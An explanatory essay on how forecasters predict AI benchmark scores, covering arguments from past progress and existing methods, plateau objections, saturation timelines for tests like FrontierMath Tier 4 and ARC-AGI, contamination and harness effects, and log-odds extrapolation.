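# Why forecasters expect fast gains on AI benchmarks: past breakthroughs, existing methods and the risk of a plateau

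## The forecasting question and the two arguments for fast progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. A benchmark forecast is a prediction, made months or years ahead, of how high the best system will score. Prediction websites, tournaments and expert panels have collected these forecasts since 2021. They are appealing partly because they can be checked against a score on a set date, while most claims about the future of AI are too vague to check.

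People who forecast large gains mostly argue that AI systems quickly mastered similar tests in the past and that known methods are enough to produce the remaining gains. People who forecast smaller gains answer that research progress stalls, that the early gains are the easy ones, and that the harder problems that remain will need new ideas. Each argument sounds reasonable in the abstract, but they lead to very different forecasts.

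### What a forecaster has to answer

A benchmark question has a named test, a date and a rule for settling the answer. The answer is usually the highest published score that any system has reached on the test by that date. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has many such questions. One example is *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), which is still open.

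| Part of the question | Content |
|---|---|
| Test | QuALITY, hard subset |
| Quantity | Highest SAT-style score, human test-takers excluded |
| Deadline | 1 January 2030 |
| Opened | 27 May 2022 |
| Date of settlement | 2 January 2030 |
| Forecasters | 11 |
| 25th percentile | 93.06 |
| 50th percentile (median) | 96.99 |
| 75th percentile | 98.85 |

The last three rows give the forecast. The forecasters see a 25% chance of a result below 93.06 (the 25th percentile) and a 25% chance of one above 98.85 (the 75th), which leaves a 50% chance of a result in between. They think the result is as likely to be above the median of 96.99 as below it. The range extends almost four points below the median but less than two above it, because no score can exceed 100.

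Forecasters call such cut-off values quantiles. They can instead start from a fixed score and estimate a probability, such as the chance that some system reaches 90 before 2030. The two formats express the same belief, since a median of 97 means a 50% chance of a score above 97.

The rule for settling a forecasting question deserves more attention than it usually gets, because two forecasters with identical views about AI can give different numbers if they read it differently. The rule has to specify whose reported scores count, and whether a system may use outside tools or make several attempts at each problem.

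It also matters when a forecast was made. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) opened in December 2021 and closed on 1 January 2025, and its 75 forecasters could revise their numbers throughout. By the end they had seen three years of results, so their final quartiles, 92.9% and 97.2%, are weak evidence of what anyone foresaw in 2021.

### The tests

Four benchmarks recur in this debate. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published two of them, MATH and MMLU, in 2021.

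MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American mathematics competitions for school students, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *MATH Level 5* that 1,324 of the test problems are at the top level. Most MATH problems cannot be solved by directly applying school methods.

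MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a collection of multiple-choice exams at high-school, college and professional level. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. According to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" means "state of the art", the best published score), forecasters at the company Hypermind predicted what the best score would be on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

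QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Its hard subset contains the questions that most people got wrong when they had little time to search the passage. An SAT-style score deducts a third of a point for every wrong answer, so random guessing among four options earns zero on average. A system that answers every question must get nearly 98% right to score 97. Another forecasting question on the same test, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), has a deadline of 1 January 2025 instead of 2030.

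FrontierMath is much harder. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems for the benchmark. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* divides the current 338 problems into a base set of 295, called Tiers 1–3, and an expansion of 43 exceptionally difficult ones, called Tier 4. A forecast for one part does not apply to the other. Epoch AI keeps all but twelve problems private. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

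The model submits a short computer program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. It may run code while it works, up to a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). These arrangements make up the harness, the software around a model during a test. Changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same.

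A "fixed" set of problems can also change, as FrontierMath's did. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original 350. A correct solution can be marked wrong if the answer key is faulty, so forecasts made before that date were for a test whose highest achievable score was unknown and somewhat below 100%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. The exact threshold is a convention. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) set it at 90% for Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, and they count an expert as expecting saturation if the expert's median forecast is at least that high. The number of such experts is not a probability of saturation, since it would be zero even if every panel member gave saturation a 40% chance.

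### Where forecasters write down their reasons

Readers need a forecaster's rationale, the written reasons given with a forecast, to know which argument led to the forecast. Two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and improve forecasts, have collected large numbers of rationales on AI.

The earlier one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports 172 questions, including ones about the best scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two figures, but her tables show 88 superforecasters answering a single question, so there can't have been only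 80.) About thirty of the experts specialized in AI.

Superforecasters are people with top-ranked records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services. Others qualified through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. As Hadshar notes, there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over to technical subjects like AI.

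Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put them into teams to discuss the questions and write joint rationales, and offered prizes for good ones. Each team rationale summarises what different members argued, so it reliably shows which arguments came up but not how much weight anyone gave them. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed its participants monthly since June 2025. They include superforecasters, members of the public and 339 experts, among them highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people from policy organisations. On questions with a numerical answer, such as the best FrontierMath score by 2030, participants give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. In the first three surveys, the experts wrote more than 460,000 words of rationales.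 Individual rationales average 92 words. Superforecasters tend to write more, with 47% of their rationales exceeding 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'.

Murphy and colleagues also warn that the panel's charts are easy to misread. A band that covers the middle half of the experts' medians measures how much the experts disagree with one another, and it can be narrow even when every expert is very unsure.

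### The case for fast progress

With the details of particular tests stripped away, the case for a high forecast runs as follows.

1. Scores on similar tests rose fast.
2. The new test is similar to those tests.
3. Existing methods can reach a high score on the new test without a new discovery.
4. People will apply those methods to it before the date.

Therefore, expect a large gain by the date.

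These premises form two arguments, which forecasters often fail to separate. Premises 1 and 2 make up an argument from track record. The forecaster derives a rate of progress from a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the present one, regardless of how the earlier gains came about. Premises 3 and 4 make up an argument from existing methods, where "existing" covers techniques already published or in use when the forecast is made, including larger or better-tuned versions of them. This second argument does not rely on past progress, so someone who had never heard of an earlier benchmark could accept both of its premises after studying the test and the available tools.

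A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made the argument from track record, proposing to take base rates from how scores improve after the paper that introduces a benchmark. The commenter's example was LAMBADA, a test in which a system predicts the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The argument does not depend on which technique produced the gain.

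One team's rationale on the date of advanced AI in the 2022 tournament includes both arguments. Hadshar quotes the team on the field's "track record of ML research of reaching milestones faster than expected" and on the scaling hypothesis, the view that "no further theoretical breakthroughs are needed to build AGI". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) These quotations are about general AI, not MATH or MMLU, and a method that can't produce AGI may still be good enough to score 90% on a written exam. The team made a similar distinction elsewhere, remarking that AI in specific domains had exceeded many expert predictions without thereby being AGI.

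Either argument can hold when the other fails. Suppose every earlier test in the reference class was solved through a new discovery, and no known method will solve the next one. Premise 3 is then false, but a forecaster may still reason that discoveries have kept arriving and another is due. Or suppose the test is the first of its kind. The argument from track record then has no earlier cases to draw on, but a high forecast is still sound if a published technique plainly solves the problems at a price a laboratory will pay.

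A little notation helps to show what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that existing methods are enough, *q* the chance that somebody then gets the high score in time, and *r* the chance that, where existing methods are not enough, a new discovery closes the gap before the date. Then

P(high score by the date) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*.

With the illustrative values *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.3, the result is 0.55. The argument from existing methods concerns only the term *pq*. If the reference class is good, a track record gives an estimate of the whole sum without splitting it into terms.

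The two arguments are logically separate, but they may share evidence. If laboratories beat earlier tests by building larger versions of their existing systems, that fact supports both premise 1 and premise 3, and a forecaster who counts it twice will be too confident.

### The plateau reply

The reply on behalf of lower forecasts comes in several versions, and they do not all threaten the same premise.

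One version predicts a plateau in research as a whole, a period in which further effort yields little gain. A forecaster who expects this can accept every fact about the past and still reject premise 2, which, read in full, requires the coming years to resemble the earlier ones, not only the problems on the test to do so. A related version concerns the problems themselves. Systems solve the easy ones first, so a rise from 10% to 50% is no guide to the rise from 50% to 90%. This version also challenges premise 2, but it doesn't require a general slowdown in research.

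Premise 1 is harder to dispute because past scores are documented, but forecasters can disagree about which period to project from. Hadshar reports that one team in the 2022 tournament traced its members' disagreement to this choice. Some projected from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while others considered AI's roughly 75-year history, including its failed optimistic predictions.

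The claim that the remainder needs new ideas denies premise 3. Again the tournament's teams put it in terms of general AI. One wrote that, in the opinion of some experts, current approaches have "fundamental limitations that cannot be solved with scaling compute or data", and another that "something better than deep learning will be needed". Even if this is true of a given benchmark, it does not by itself justify a low forecast. In the example above, cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the chance of a high score only from 0.55 to 0.40, because a discovery may still come in time. Lowering it to 0.20 also requires cutting *r* from 0.3 to 0.05. A forecaster who gives a low forecast because new ideas are necessary must therefore also show that they will not arrive before the date, and rationales often leave this out.

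Premise 4 gets the least discussion, perhaps because AI companies so visibly want high scores. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looks at the rationales that a few dozen respondents gave in a later survey, including some on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Many respondents expected companies to hold back good Cybench results, since a high score might suggest that a system was good at cyberattacks and bring unwelcome scrutiny. A system could then be capable of a higher score than the best one published. The fear of withheld results proved exaggerated. Other respondents did not extrapolate from earlier scores and wrote that they expected the test to be quite hard. The Epoch AI reviewer found it unclear how such a remark leads to a numerical forecast.

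## Fast gains on similar tests as evidence about the next one

Forecasters who rely on past progress pick some earlier benchmarks, measure how long AI systems took to reach a high score on each after its launch, judge which benchmarks resemble the new one, and estimate a rate of progress from those. Different choices at each step can change the forecast by years.

### How long earlier benchmarks lasted

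*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares 39 models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. It treats a score of 90% as saturation, the same threshold that Murphy and colleagues chose for FrontierMath. The best score rose on all 14 benchmarks, but different benchmarks crossed 90% at very different times.

The table applies that threshold to eight well-known tests. SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks with one average score. ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on coloured grids, in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, is interactive. In SWE-bench, a system has to fix real bugs in open-source software. Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law.

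| Benchmark | Launch | Early best score | Later scores | Months to 90% | Changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | June 2016 | 7.3% | 49% within a year; 86.4% (May 2020) | more than 47 | The 2020 system saw worked examples in a new fill-in-the-blank format |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | 90.3 (Jan 2021) | 20 | None of note |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | about 20% (2020 contest) | about 33% (early 2024); 87.5% (Dec 2024); 90.5% (Dec 2025) | 73 | Different hidden test set; far more computation per puzzle |
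| MMLU | Sept 2020 | 43.9% | 86.4% (March 2023); 90.0% (Dec 2023) | 39 | The 90.0% drew on 32 sampled answers per question |
| SWE-bench | Oct 2023 | 2% | 33% (Aug 2024); 80.9% (Nov 2025) | more than 25 | From Aug 2024, a screened subset of 500 problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 13.4% | 44.7% (early 2026) | more than 13 | None of note |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | 38% (March 2026); 88% (June 2026); 98% (Sept 2026) | 14 | Tenfold token budget; corrected problem set |
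| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% (Sept 2026) | 5, or unfinished | Two harnesses |

The two scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the early score on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests.

Five of the eight tests have passed 90% if the higher ARC-AGI-3 result counts. They took 5, 14, 20, 39 and 73 months, a median of 20. Most people who reason from past benchmarks calculate roughly this median, which is biased because it leaves out the tests that had not reached 90% at their last listed score. Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which takes into account that each unfinished case has lasted at least as long as it was observed. Applied to all eight tests, it gives a median of 39 months, whichever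 ARC-AGI-3 result one accepts. With only eight tests, that figure is still rough, and the range of 5 to 73 months is more informative than either median.

Recent tests seem to saturate faster. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, one speaker estimates that most benchmarks now saturate within months and that very good ones last a year or two. This is partly an artefact of when the tests were launched. A test launched in July 2025 can't have taken 39 months by October 2026, so any recent test that has already saturated must have done so quickly. But that doesn't explain the whole difference, because FrontierMath Tier 4 started at about 5% and still crossed 90% in less time than SuperGLUE, which started above 70%.

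### The Tier 4 series

FrontierMath Tier 4 is worth examining closely because Epoch AI ran most of the evaluations itself and logged what it changed. Version 1 had 50 problems, and scores cover only the 48 private ones.

| Date | System | Score | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 2% | v1; connection errors on 8 of 48 problems |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | v1 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | v1; larger token budget; 3 problems lost to errors |
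| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | v1; run by hand; two faulty problems repaired |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | v1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | v2, after the correction |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | v2; OpenAI's figure |

Grok 4 did not hold the record in July 2025. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, puts the best launch score at about 5%. The entries for Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, whose log also dates the change in token budget to November 2025. Epoch AI then allowed models ten times as many tokens per problem, because they were increasingly running out, and reran a selection of recent models. A line drawn from July to November therefore joins results from two different harnesses.

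Single runs also understate what systems could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six problems but together solved eight. By March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, models had solved 20 of the 48 problems at least once, though the best single run solved 18. The number of problems solved at least once is a useful early sign of how high the next single-run record may be.

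The big jump, from 38% to 88%, came between March and June 2026. Epoch AI published the corrected version during that time, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which leaves 41 private ones if neither public problem was removed. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18. If those solutions all remained valid and it failed every corrected problem, its score would rise from 38% to 44%. If it also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 30 out of 41, or 73%. The correction alone could therefore account for 6 to 35 of the 50 points. Leaving aside luck between runs, the other 15 or more are a real gain over three months.

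Scores on version 2 can be compared with one another. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% and Fable 5 at 88%. In September, OpenAI claimed 98% for its model in *GPT-6 Astra*. Days later the model solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and, according to 量子位, Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

### What a survey of sixty benchmarks found

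A hand-picked list of eight may have been chosen to make a point. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) selected benchmarks more systematically. They found 190 in 61 reports that AI developers published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited ones from the research literature. They dropped tests that had unclear scoring, lacked up-to-date results or involved images, and kept those from developers' reports only if they appeared in at least five. After adding more of the scarce types, such as multilingual tests, they had 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each one's age, size, format and authorship.

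Their definition of saturation differs from the 90% rule. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest score anyone has observed. To measure this they compare the best model with the fifth best. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be their scores as fractions and *n* the number of problems. The expected noise in the difference is

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* ),

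and the saturation index is

*S* = exp( −[(*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE]² ).

An index near 1 means the gap between the two models is small compared with the noise. The formula uses the square root of *n* instead of the textbook *n*, which keeps very large tests from dominating the results. It also makes the noise much larger, since a test with 400 problems counts as if it had 20.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7), and 14 of those reached 0.9. The share at or above 0.7 rose from 42.9% among tests less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five years. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but in a regression with all the recorded properties, age and number of problems were the most consistent predictors, with older tests more saturated and larger tests less so. Neither public answers nor a multiple-choice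 format made a detectable difference. Tests curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

A test on which every model fails most of the problems can count as more saturated under this index than one that is nearly solved. On a test of 400 problems where the best model scores 92% and the fifth best 88%, the index is 0.84. If those scores are 32% and 28%, it is 0.93. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and call such a cluster of low scores stagnation, which a new kind of model may end, but their count of 29 tests doesn't separate stagnant tests from solved ones.

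The finding about size also deserves less weight, because the index is calculated partly from the number of problems. A larger *n* shrinks the noise term and lowers the index even if nothing else about the test changes. The count of saturated tests also depends on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √*n* with *n*, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The survey still gives modest support to the argument from track record. Nearly half of the prominent tests can no longer separate leading models, and many of them reached that point within two years, though the survey does not measure how long any of them took.

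### Which benchmarks get remembered

A weakness of both lists is that they contain only benchmarks people kept using. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, give an idea of how many benchmarks such lists leave out. They collected 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from Papers With Code, then the largest store of AI results. Only 1,935 of them (51%) had results from three or more dates. Only 654, about 17% of the collection, had the five or more entries over at least a year that the researchers needed to compare the shapes of progress curves.

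A forecaster who recalls famous tests is drawing on something like that 17%, or on the most famous part of it. The missing tests would not necessarily have shown slower progress, since a benchmark may lack results because it is hard, but also because it is dull or little known. People also tend to write forecasting questions about tests that companies already compete on, so the famous ones may be the right comparison. The bias is worst for tests that became famous because progress on them was fast, as some surely did.

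Akhtar and colleagues found that, after controlling for a benchmark's age, neither its citations nor its appearances in developers' reports were significantly associated with saturation. This is some evidence against the idea that popularity alone identifies the benchmarks that saturate quickly, but their sample included hardly any obscure benchmarks for comparison.

Designers write new benchmarks because current models do well on the old ones, and they keep the problems that current models fail, which partly explains the low scores at launch. A test can start near zero either because it is far beyond AI or because its designers removed the problems that current models could solve. In the second case, scores may rise quickly with the next generation of models, even without a great advance.

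Even on well-used benchmarks, progress often started slowly or levelled off. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 progress curves (some benchmarks have several measures) into three groups by shape. The largest group, with 460 curves, resembled continuous growth. Another 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed nearly flat for a while before rising sharply. The curves that levelled off did so near the best result ever reported for that benchmark, which may be well below a perfect score. Some levelled off because no problems were left to solve, and others because researchers ran out of ideas or lost interest.

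ARC-AGI-1 belongs with the 241. Its best score rose from about 20% in 2020 to about 33% in early 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% within the competition's cost limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Scores on MATH also jumped suddenly in 2022. A forecaster relying only on ARC-AGI-1 would have seen gains of about three points a year in early 2024 but, a year later, a gain of more than fifty points in one year, counting the higher o3 score. When scores on a test stall and then jump, the average yearly gain is far from the gain in almost any actual year, so a forecaster also needs to estimate the chance of a jump before the deadline.

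### Two reference classes for one test

A forecaster predicting in July 2025 when the best score on the newly launched Tier 4 would pass 90% could have defended more than one reference class. One was written tests with short, checkable answers that all the large companies report. SuperGLUE had taken 20 months to reach 90% and MMLU 39, and the midpoint of about 30 months gives January 2028. Another was tests that experts had designed to resist memorised patterns, such as ARC-AGI-1, which had not reached 90% after 68 months. Even if Tier 4 took only that long, the date would be March 2031. The best score actually passed 90% in September 2026. The two forecasts were more than three years apart and both were too late, the second by four and a half years.

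Simply choosing the faster class is risky, as a test that is still open shows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. It resembles Tier 4 in its publisher, subject and expert selection, and a lifetime of 14 months would put it above 90% before the end of 2027. But to score on it, a system has to solve open research questions. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who helped to classify the problems, roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. If all of those were solved within a single year, the same pace would take between 12 and 21 years to solve the 62 problems needed to pass 90%.

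Both calculations are crude. The slow one assumes a constant pace, though the pace has probably been rising, and it relies on scattered successes, whereas the benchmark will give every problem a fixed budget. The fast one assumes that unsolved problems behave like problems with a known answer, and nobody knows whether all 68 can be solved. No amount of data on past benchmarks would decide between the two calculations, because they differ on whether open problems are the same kind of thing as very hard exercises. That is a question about mathematics and AI systems, and the history of other tests gives only indirect evidence about it.

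Part of the difficulty is that tests can cover the same subject but differ in how a system earns points, how much money companies spend on them or how many problems they contain. It helps if forecasters say which kind of similarity they think matters, because other people can then dispute it. A general claim such as "benchmarks get saturated quickly" doesn't specify which kind the forecast relies on.

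### Whether the past gains were real

Sceptics also argue that, although the published scores are real, they exaggerate what the systems learned. If so, a rate of improvement taken from those scores is too high for a clean new test. Sceptics usually cite contamination (test problems or answers in a model's training data), faulty problems and favourable harnesses together, although the three do not all shift scores in the same direction.

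SWE-bench had both faulty tests and problems that had leaked into training data. OpenAI produced the "Verified" subset in 2024 by having software developers screen the original problems and discard bad ones. In February 2026 it published an audit of the subset and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The audit examined 138 of the 500 problems, all of which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

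The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If correct solutions always failed on those, a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the accepted repairs would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The faulty problems therefore lowered scores and made the end of the series look like a plateau. Contamination had the opposite effect, since a model that has seen the accepted repair can reproduce the details that the faulty test cases require. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to how fast coding ability rose, and nobody can measure the error without repeating the old evaluations on clean problems. A careful forecaster would leave SWE-bench's last year out of the reference class.

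Errors in FrontierMath problems mostly lowered the models' scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%. Before the errors were discovered, their effect on scores had begun to look like a limit on AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an analysis from October 2025, pooled many runs of different models. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that more attempts would solve few new problems. The title's claim may have been right about the models of that month, but it relied on an answer key with errors in it, and eight months later Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. Correcting the key raised scores, so the objection that faulty problems inflate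 progress is wrong about the level of FrontierMath scores. It is partly right about how fast they rose, because the correction made several months of hidden progress appear all at once.

The harness can matter as much as a new model. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026 with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. With a custom adapter, the same model came close to a perfect score (99.9%, according to OpenAI). The 37-point gap is larger than most benchmarks' gains in a year, and none of it reflects progress over time.

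To measure how much models have improved, a forecaster should compare scores from the same harness, and by that standard ARC-AGI-3 was not saturated in September. But a forecaster predicting the best published score has reason to count the adapter, unless the settlement rule excludes it, because companies will keep building such software. Starting a series with the standard harness and ending it with the adapter would give a misleading rate of progress.

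Contamination is harder to see than a change of harness, but rebuilding a test can expose it. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the Italian company noze, reports that the model's score on a security benchmark drops from 100% to 39% in a version without historical vulnerabilities. The old vulnerabilities are public, so a model may have been trained on descriptions of them. The drop does not prove that 61 points came from memorization, since the replacement problems may be harder, but it is a reason not to take a perfect score on public material at face value.

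### Private and newly written problems

Defenders of the track record reply that scores have also risen where leaked answers can't be the cause. Tier 4 provides a natural test because OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems in version 1, along with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the rest. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the other 20.

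| Model | Solved of the 28 that OpenAI has | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (in either of two runs) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes from the middle row that there is no evidence of over-fitting. That is fair, but a stronger conclusion would require the two groups of problems to be equally hard. If the 20 unseen problems are easier, they could mask a small benefit from access to the other 28. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, scoring 52% on those and 42% on the rest. Epoch AI found neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference statistically significant. The 88% scored by Anthropic's Fable 5 is better evidence, because OpenAI's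 access is exclusive and cannot have helped a competitor's model.

Keeping problems private does not remove every shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently with the help of a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI permits models to search for such papers. Finding an obscure paper and seeing that it applies is a real research skill, but it is not the skill the author meant to test.

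If leaked answers were the main reason benchmarks saturate, private benchmarks should also take longer to saturate than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues found no such difference and advise designers not to rely on secrecy. But their sample contained only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones, so the comparison would detect only a very large difference. Tier 4's divided problem set is stronger evidence, even though it concerns a single test.

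Problems written after a model's training offer another check. In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians from many fields contributed ten research-level problems, and paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the AI systems' proofs. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that the best model got six or seven of the ten basically right. The seventh is uncertain because a proof passed if its flaws were minor and easy to patch. Ten problems are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the high Tier 4 scores of the same month, and leaked answers can't explain it.

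New problems can't easily show how fast AI systems are improving. A score on fresh problems shows how good a system is on one date, but the argument from track record depends on repeating the same measurement over years, by which time the problems are no longer fresh. FrontierMath Erdős may avoid this limitation, because an open problem has no answer to leak until somebody solves it. But its scores will depend on human checking, which Epoch AI expects to be hard.

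## Turning a past rate into a predicted score

To turn past scores into a forecast, forecasters have to assume how the trend will continue. They often do this by eye, but most end up close to one of three rules: the best score stays the same, rises by the same number of percentage points each year, or rises by the same amount each year in log-odds, a scale on which S-shaped growth becomes a straight line. The choice matters most when AI systems still score close to zero.

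### Points and log-odds

Under the no-change rule, the forecast equals the latest score. Few people expect an AI benchmark score to stay the same for several years, but the rule is a useful baseline and is roughly what the strictest form of the plateau argument implies.

Most people assume, without thinking about it, that a score will keep rising by the same number of percentage points each year. If the best score rose from 30% to 40% last year, they expect 50% next year. This rule has to fail eventually, because it would put the score at an impossible 110% in seven years.

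A straight line in log-odds avoids that. If systems solve a share *p* of the problems, the odds are *p* divided by 1 − *p*, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

*L* = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) ).

The forecaster converts past scores to *L*, extends a straight line to the chosen date and converts the result back:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*L*)).

Adding a constant to *L* every year multiplies the odds by the same factor each time. In percentage points, the score rises slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near the ceiling, which it never passes.

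| Rise in score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 45% to 55% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

A forecaster who thinks in percentage points treats the first two rows as equal, although the rise from 2% to 4% is more than three times as large in log-odds. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says his own forecasts were too low partly because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to 20%. This is approximately right in log-odds, where the exact equivalent is from 10% to 18.5%.

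The error from extrapolating in percentage points grows with the length of the forecast. Suppose the best score on a new test rises from 2% to 4% in its first year. Five more years at the same pace would bring it to 14% if the pace is measured in percentage points, but 60% if it is measured in log-odds. Near the ceiling the bias reverses, and a straight line in percentage points reaches 100% too soon.

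Log-odds also have problems. A score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite value, so the line can't start from a test on which every system scores 0%. At very low scores, a few lucky answers change the slope a lot. The formula also assumes that scores run from 0% to 100%, but guessing can raise the minimum and faulty problems can lower the maximum. The usual correction is to subtract the guessing rate *g* from the raw score *p* and divide by the usable range, (*p* − *g*) / (*c* − *g*), where *c* is the highest attainable score. With a guessing rate of 25% and no faulty problems, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%.

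### A worked example on FrontierMath

The best score on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath was 19% when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed its members about the benchmark in 2025. Todd, who joined the panel that August, puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. What would each rule have predicted for mid-September 2026 from the first two scores alone?

The panel's surveys began in June and Todd made his forecasts in August or later, so the 19% could date from the start or the end of that summer. The calculation is worth doing with both dates.

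The larger complication is that the last score comes from a different version of the test. In its 12 June 2026 update, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the original 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another 5. If correct solutions to those 128 problems were always marked wrong, the highest possible score on the old version, barring luck, was about 57%. Dividing the two earlier scores by that ceiling raises them from 19% to 33% and from 40% to 70%. The table gives the forecasts with and without this adjustment.

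| Rule | Published scores, 19% in mid-June | Published scores, 19% in mid-August | Adjusted scores, mid-June | Adjusted scores, mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Straight line in points | 67% | 79% | 117% | 138% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 72% | 82% | 94% | 98% |

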